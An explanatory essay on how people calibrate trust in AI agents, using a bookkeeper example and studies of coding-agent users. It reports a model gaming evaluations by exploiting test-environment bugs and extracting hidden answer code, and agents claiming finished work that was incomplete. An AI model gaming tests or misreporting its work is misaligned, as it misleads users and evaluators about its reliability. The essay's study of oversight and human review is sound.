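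A strong model plausibly raises people's expectations on questions it will get wrong, because it gives them more successes to generalise from. But these scores are weak evidence that a careful user would be better off with a weaker model. At the 99% setting, the score measures almost entirely how much people doubted the wrong answers, and by that measure GPT-4 and Alpaca differed by only one or two percentage points. The comparison used 500 pairs of questions and estimated beliefs, so a difference that small could easily be chance. The score is also an average over errors, so it reflects almost none of the benefit of GPT-4 making fewer of them.

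Some of Biswas and colleagues' results suggest that people may carry over too much trust even when they know the task has changed. An AI company can reduce the resulting errors by making its models' abilities more predictable. Vafa and colleagues also suggest testing interfaces that help people see where a model performs well.

### New versions of the same agent

When an agent's maker updates it, its users have to generalise from the old version to the new one. They may do this badly even if the new version is better. Suppose the bookkeeper has learned that her agent is good at routine invoices and poor at unusual ones. She gives it the 80 routine invoices in every 100 and does the other 20 herself, getting 16 of them right. Then an update improves the agent overall but makes it slightly worse at the routine ones:

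| Correct invoices | Routine (80) | Unusual (20) | Agent alone (100) | With her usual division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 78 | 12 | 90 | 94 |
| New version | 76 | 19 | 95 | 92 |

The agent now gets five more invoices right in every 100, but the team gets two fewer. She could get 95 right by delegating everything, but her experience with the old version discourages her from doing so. She is also unlikely to discover the improvement, because she never gives the agent the kind of invoice it has improved on. On routine invoices she would see four errors in 80 instead of two, which she could easily attribute to bad luck.

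Long experience with the old version makes a change harder to notice. Suppose an agent got 900 of a user's last 1,000 invoices right, and a new version gets only 35 of the next 50 right. If she counts all the old results equally with the new ones, she will expect 935 out of 1,050, or 89%. But the update may have changed the agent's accuracy, so the old results are weaker evidence about the new version. If she starts by expecting 90% but gives that estimate the weight of only 10 invoices, the same 50 results lower it to 73%. If she gets 80% right on her own, she would delegate at 89% but not at 73%.

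How much she should still rely on her past experience with the agent depends on the update. A minor fix might leave nearly all of that experience relevant, while a new underlying model might make most of it useless. She may have no way to tell which has happened, especially if the agent's name and appearance stay the same. Giving more weight to recent results would then help her notice a change, although it would make her trust needlessly volatile if the agent never changed.

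Her colleagues' opinions can become outdated in the same way. The colleague who rated the agent 0.5 may have been using last month's version. In Guo and colleagues' model, his rating would lower her trust in the current version even if both of them had judged their own versions correctly. He would have to tell her which version he had rated, which he may not know.

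## From observed performance to calibrated reliance

Suppose that after an update the bookkeeper checks ten invoices and the agent gets all ten right. From these ten invoices alone, she can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 26%, but she can't conclude that it no longer makes mistakes. An agent that gets 26% of its invoices wrong would still get ten in a row right about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05.

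For longer runs, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of invoices. After 100 invoices without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%.

The number of faultless invoices she needs to see in a row depends on how well she does the work herself. She is right 70% of the time, so nine are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent is better than she is. She would need 59 if she were right 95% of the time, and 299 if she were right 99% of the time.

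### When a reputation should outweigh experience

As with the speed-dating model, a test on similar cases should be weighted by the number of outcomes in it. If the agent got 90% right on 2,000 invoices like the bookkeeper's, ten correct results on her own invoices would raise her estimate of its accuracy only to 90.05%.

However, the agent may do better at some firms than at others. Suppose the test covered many firms, and accuracy averages p across them with a standard deviation of s. The Beta distribution with that average and spread has a prior weight of

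n0 = p(1−p)/s² − 1

Testing more invoices can't raise the weight above this. It makes the average more precise, but doesn't show whether her firm is above or below it. The table shows what she should believe if the average is 90% and the agent then gets only five of her first ten invoices right:

| Standard deviation between firms | Weight of the test, in outcomes | Expected accuracy after 5 of 10 |
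|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 99 | 86% |
| 5 points | 35 | 81% |
| 10 points | 8 | 68% |

She should keep delegating in the first two cases and stop in the third. So ten of her own invoices can outweigh a test on thousands if the agent's accuracy varies a lot between firms. She probably won't know how much it varies, but she can ask whether the test included firms and invoices like hers.

By this standard, the people in the Tetris experiment who let performance override reputation weren't necessarily hasty, because they could watch the agent do exactly the task they were delegating.

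### What a short run cannot show

Suppose the agent approves a forged $20,000 invoice once in every 1,000 invoices. The expected loss is $20 per invoice, so a $3 check that catches the forgeries is well worth it. But checking will usually seem to her like a waste of time, because she has a 99% chance of seeing no such error in ten invoices, a 90% chance in a hundred and a 37% chance even in a thousand.

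Some kinds of action may not come up in a short trial. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used Claude to classify 998,481 actions that AI agents took through its programming interface. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these actions occur at random, a user who watches ten actions has a 92% chance of seeing none of them and learning only how the agent handles actions she could undo.

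Early experience may also come from easy tasks. METR measures AI systems by their *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a system completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. A system with an 11-hour horizon may well complete ten five-minute tasks without an error and then fail half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours.

An agent can also succeed by means that won't work later, or that its user wouldn't accept. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how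 METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

A user who checks only whether the finished program passes its tests would count the cheating as success, and her impression of the model would correspond to the last row. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. So METR, which had watched the model closely, gave more weight to outside information than to its own measurement. (Some of that information came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post.)

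The bookkeeper could run into the same problem if she tests her agent on last year's invoices. If it can open last year's ledger, it may copy the answers and get every invoice right, then do much worse on new ones. She would have to look at how it reached its answers to find out whether it had copied them.

A developer who accepts an AI agent's report of success without checking the work may count a failure as a success. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. About 41% said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

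### Comparing the agent with oneself

People delegate more when they believe an agent is more accurate, as Biswas and colleagues found, but the right choice also depends on what they could do themselves and what their time is worth. If the aim is to keep costs down, the bookkeeper should delegate when

agent's error rate × cost of an error < her error rate × cost of an error + cost of her time

Suppose she is right 95% of the time and the agent is right 90% of the time, an error costs $10 to fix, and handling an invoice herself takes $2 worth of her time. Delegating costs $1.00 per invoice on average and doing it herself costs $2.50, so she should delegate even though the agent is less accurate. If an error costs $100, delegating costs $10 and doing it herself costs $7, so she should do it herself.

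The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey seem to make a similar comparison. When they chose to work without an agent, 59% said it was because the task would be faster or easier to do themselves, and 38% because guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort. But 51% said they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, a reason that has little to do with how reliable the agent is.

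This comparison only helps if people judge both themselves and the AI well. The programmers who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down show how badly people can misjudge. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to help by estimating how likely the person and the AI each were to be right. Their 293 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as their jobs. The AI was right 70% of the time. To estimate a participant's chance of being right, the system fitted simple decision rules to her answers on a few cases, let her revise the rules, and checked how well they did on similar cases with known answers.

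| What participants received | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| Advice with the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| Advice with both sides' estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Advice, but only after deciding alone when they were the likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| Advice, except when they were the likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Showing the AI's confidence alone didn't help, because people agreed more with both its right and wrong answers. The three methods that used both the person's and the AI's chances of being right did better, mainly because people followed wrong advice less often. The evidence is strongest for making people decide first (p = 0.027 against the confidence condition). The other two methods fell just short of significance (p = 0.078 for each).

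Participants and the AI were about equally accurate in this task, so knowing which of them to trust on a given case was very useful. If an agent is better than its user on nearly every case, the user gains little from deciding case by case, because the answer is almost always to trust the agent.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues proposed two measures of appropriate reliance in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). A person answers, sees the AI's advice and answers again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas:

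- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which she ends up right, out of those where she was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which she ends up right, out of those where she was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Suppose the bookkeeper gets 70 of 100 invoices right at first and the agent gets 80 right. On 56 invoices both are right, on 24 only the agent is, on 14 only she is, and on 6 both are wrong. How well she does depends on when she switches to the agent's answer:

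| When she switches | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| At random, in half of disagreements | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| Always | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| In 18 of the 24 and 7 of the 14 | 75% | 50% | 81 |

In the first three rows she isn't telling good advice from bad, and the two measures add up to 100%. In the last row they add up to 125%, so she can tell good advice from bad to some extent. This sum is a useful test of any remedy. If relative AI reliance rises by 20 points and relative self-reliance falls by 20, the sum stays the same, and people have become more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging when they should.

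Even in the last row, she gets only one more invoice right than if she had accepted all the advice. A person who can spot some errors may still gain almost nothing from doing so, because she also rejects good advice.

The measures judge each choice by its outcome. If the bookkeeper knows only that the agent is right more often than she is, the best she can do is always switch to its answer, yet her relative self-reliance is then zero. Henrique and Santos (2025) also judge choices by outcome in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, where they define miscalibration as the reward a team loses by not acting on the best opinion. If the bookkeeper can choose only between her answer and the agent's, she could get at most 94 invoices right, so she loses 14 by always switching. Some of that loss comes from missing information rather than misplaced trust.

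Both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures also require the person to answer first. If she delegates an invoice without looking at it, nobody knows whether she would have got it right. The measures also use only the cases where either the person or the AI is right, but not both, which here is 38 of the 100 invoices. In an experiment with 20 questions, each person's score might depend on three to five answers.

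### Accuracy statements and explanations

Stating the AI's accuracy for each type of work is an easy remedy. The bookkeeper's agent was better than she was on routine invoices and worse on unusual ones, so with a figure for each she would know how to divide the work. Lai and Tan's results suggest that "right on 12 of 20 unusual invoices" may work better than "60% accurate". Ma and colleagues went further and showed people, for every case, how likely they and the AI each were to be right. But 25% of the people who saw these estimates ignored them, and 23% doubted that the system could estimate their ability. One person objected that the AI didn't know them.

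The evidence that explanations help people calibrate their reliance is weaker. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had relative AI reliance between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than those who saw feature-based explanations. But their relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. The two comparisons use different baselines and the ranges are wide, but the examples seem to have mostly made people more willing to follow the AI.

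*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, they raised agreement with right and wrong advice by about the same amount. If an AI is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to improve their results, even if they learn nothing about when it fails.

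*Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe plausible-sounding explanations without examining them closely. It proposes giving supportive explanations only when a user's trust is low, so that they counter undertrust without adding to overtrust.

Showing how an agent calculated its answer might help more, because people can check the calculation. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was correct either 65% or 90% of the time. Some participants saw only the aid's final scores for each vehicle. Others also saw which hazards had affected the scores and by how much.

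When people saw only the final scores, they used good advice from the 65% aid less accurately than good advice from the 90% aid. This difference disappeared when they saw the full calculation. But the calculation didn't help people catch bad advice from the 90% aid. They correctly rejected 65% of it with the calculation and 67% without it.

Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people looked less closely at the calculation when the aid was usually right. People who had the calculation rejected 76% of bad advice from the 65% reliable aid, compared with 65% of bad advice from the 90% reliable aid. But the evidence is thin. The reported p-value of 0.02 appears to come from a one-sided test and would be about 0.04 in a two-sided test. Transparency and reliability also did not interact significantly (p = 0.12). The 90% reliable aid gave wrong information on only about 12 missions, and its recommendation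 was still correct on some of those, so each person had few chances to catch an error.

### Outcome feedback and practice with failures

Gegoff and colleagues told participants after every mission whether the aid's plan and information had been correct. People still accepted about a third of the bad recommendations from the 90% reliable aid, so feedback on every case isn't always enough to stop them from following bad advice. Everyone got this feedback, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

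Users who check a reliable agent's work mostly see it succeed. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a user who needs to see 25 errors to recognise the pattern would have to check about 500 cases. A trainer could instead plant errors in a practice session. With six errors in twenty invoices, the bookkeeper would learn much sooner what the agent's mistakes look like.

But she would also see an agent that is right only 70% of the time, and if she expected the same accuracy at work, she would undertrust it. The trainer therefore has to tell her the real error rate, and to calibrate her trust well, she has to give that reported rate more weight than the performance she has just seen.

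The planted errors also need to resemble the real ones. If all six are smudged totals, she may learn to check totals and still miss an invoice the agent assigned to last year's supplier.

### Warnings when reliance looks wrong

Okamura and Yamada proposed in 2020 that a system should monitor how people rely on it and prompt them when their reliance looks wrong. Knowing when to prompt is difficult. Suppose a warning appears on 80% of the agent's errors and on 20% of its correct answers. If the agent is right 90% of the time, 100 invoices produce 8 justified warnings and 18 false ones. If it is right 99% of the time, about 96% of the warnings are false, and the bookkeeper would have good reason to ignore them.

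Ma and colleagues' results are encouraging because their system changed what people did in real time. When it made participants decide before seeing the AI's advice, 53% said they put more thought into the task. But in cases where the AI had low confidence but was right, participants from whom the system withheld the advice altogether did worse than those who saw the AI's confidence (p = 0.032), perhaps because they had got used to working without the advice.

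Henrique and Santos tested a more general method, an algorithm that learns from past cases whose opinion to trust in which circumstances. Applied to data from earlier studies, it would have raised the teams' rewards by 10% to 38% if the teams had followed its recommendations. No participant saw those recommendations, and some people would probably have ignored them, as a quarter of those who saw Ma and colleagues' estimates did.

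### Learning what an AI's confidence means

A confidence score estimates how likely the AI is to be right about a particular case, so it could help a person decide when to rely on an agent that is good but imperfect. It helps only if she knows how often the AI is right at a given score. AI systems often report 90% confidence but are right much less often than that.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. On each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched moving dots for one second and then saw which colour an AI thought was more common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The two colours were in fact equally common, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence followed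 one of four patterns:

| Pattern | When to believe the AI | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence almost completely. The reversed pattern, in which the AI was more likely to be right when it was less confident, was much harder. Average accuracy rose by 27 points, about as much as with the other patterns, but 44% of the reversed group were right on 60% or fewer of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% of each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers counted these people as non-learners.

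Twenty trials are too few to classify individuals reliably. Someone who only guessed would have a 13% chance of counting as a learner, and someone whose true accuracy was 70% would have a 23% chance of counting as a non-learner. But such errors can't explain so large a difference between the groups.

Li and Steyvers described the learning with a model in which a person turns the AI's stated confidence c into her own belief v that it is right:

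log(v/(1−v)) = b + w × log(c/(1−c))

Here b is her baseline trust in the AI and w is how strongly she responds to its confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, she takes that confidence at face value. If w is negative, she trusts the AI less when it is more confident. After each trial she adjusts both numbers according to how far the outcome was from what she expected.

With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 on average, while w rose to about 2.8. At the start, a typical participant would have been about 70% sure that the AI was right when it stated 60% confidence. By the end, she would have been only 32% sure. This was still too high, since under the experiment's settings the AI was right less than 5% of the time at that confidence level, but it was low enough that she would usually reject the answer.

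With the reversed pattern, learners ended with an average w of about −2.2, while non-learners ended at about zero. The non-learners had apparently stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned that it was a bad one.

The experiment made learning easy. Participants saw about 25 errors in 50 trials, were told the correct answer immediately, and had confidence scores that an ideal observer could have used to be right 97% of the time. A real agent's confidence usually separates right from wrong answers far less clearly, and its user may not learn the truth for weeks. Li and Steyvers have shown that people can learn to read an AI's confidence under good conditions, but it remains an open question whether the bookkeeper could do so in an ordinary month.

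### How users of coding agents change with experience

Coding agents provide field evidence on what people do after long experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they chose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.)

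Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, with new users checking each action beforehand and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the higher rate of interruptions doesn't show that experienced users are more watchful. Suppose a user objects in 9% of turns throughout. As a beginner, she can refuse an action when the agent asks for permission, so only some of her objections appear as interruptions. Once she approves everything automatically, interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent during a turn, so her interruptions rise even though she objects no more often.

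The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations. People who dislike the agent stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions probably trusted it more from the beginning. Anthropic acknowledges that users may have found the setting that suits them. They may also be tired of the approval prompts.

Approval rates don't measure whether people approve the right things. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Suppose 30 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 and a reviewer who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the random reviewer catches only about one dangerous prompt on average.

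Anthropic also measured how well people catch dangerous actions. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another, but by the calculation for faultless invoices, nearly 6% of prompts could still be dangerous.

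These figures probably overstate how careless people are at work. The testers used an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Those who had clicked through more than 50 prompts may also have been less careful to begin with. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in human review looking weak.

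Other evidence also suggests that acceptance is a poor guide to quality. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. When the agent wrote virtually all the code in a session, developers kept 65.0% of the lines it produced, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves. But the code from the sessions written almost entirely by the agent introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as the jointly written code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher acceptance could reflect either better-targeted output or less scrutiny. The sessions may also have involved different kinds of software.

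In the same data, users interrupted the agents in 4.5% of turns but pushed back against the agents' output in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. A study that counted only interruptions would miss most of the times users noticed a problem.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still be careless about its other actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or accessing the internet, without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, which is not a significant difference. Reading the code won't show a developer that the agent also deleted a file or exposed a password.

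Developers who knew about security or privacy problems with agents didn't report being more careful either. Of these, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of any. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The survey relied on self-reports, so developers who knew about incidents may also have been more willing to admit to careless approvals.

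If developers matched their reliance to what agents do well, the autonomy they grant should depend heavily on the activity. In the survey, differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Some of the remaining 70.3% may come from developers adjusting to their own agent's strengths. But the average developer gave an agent nearly as much autonomy in security work as in writing documentation.
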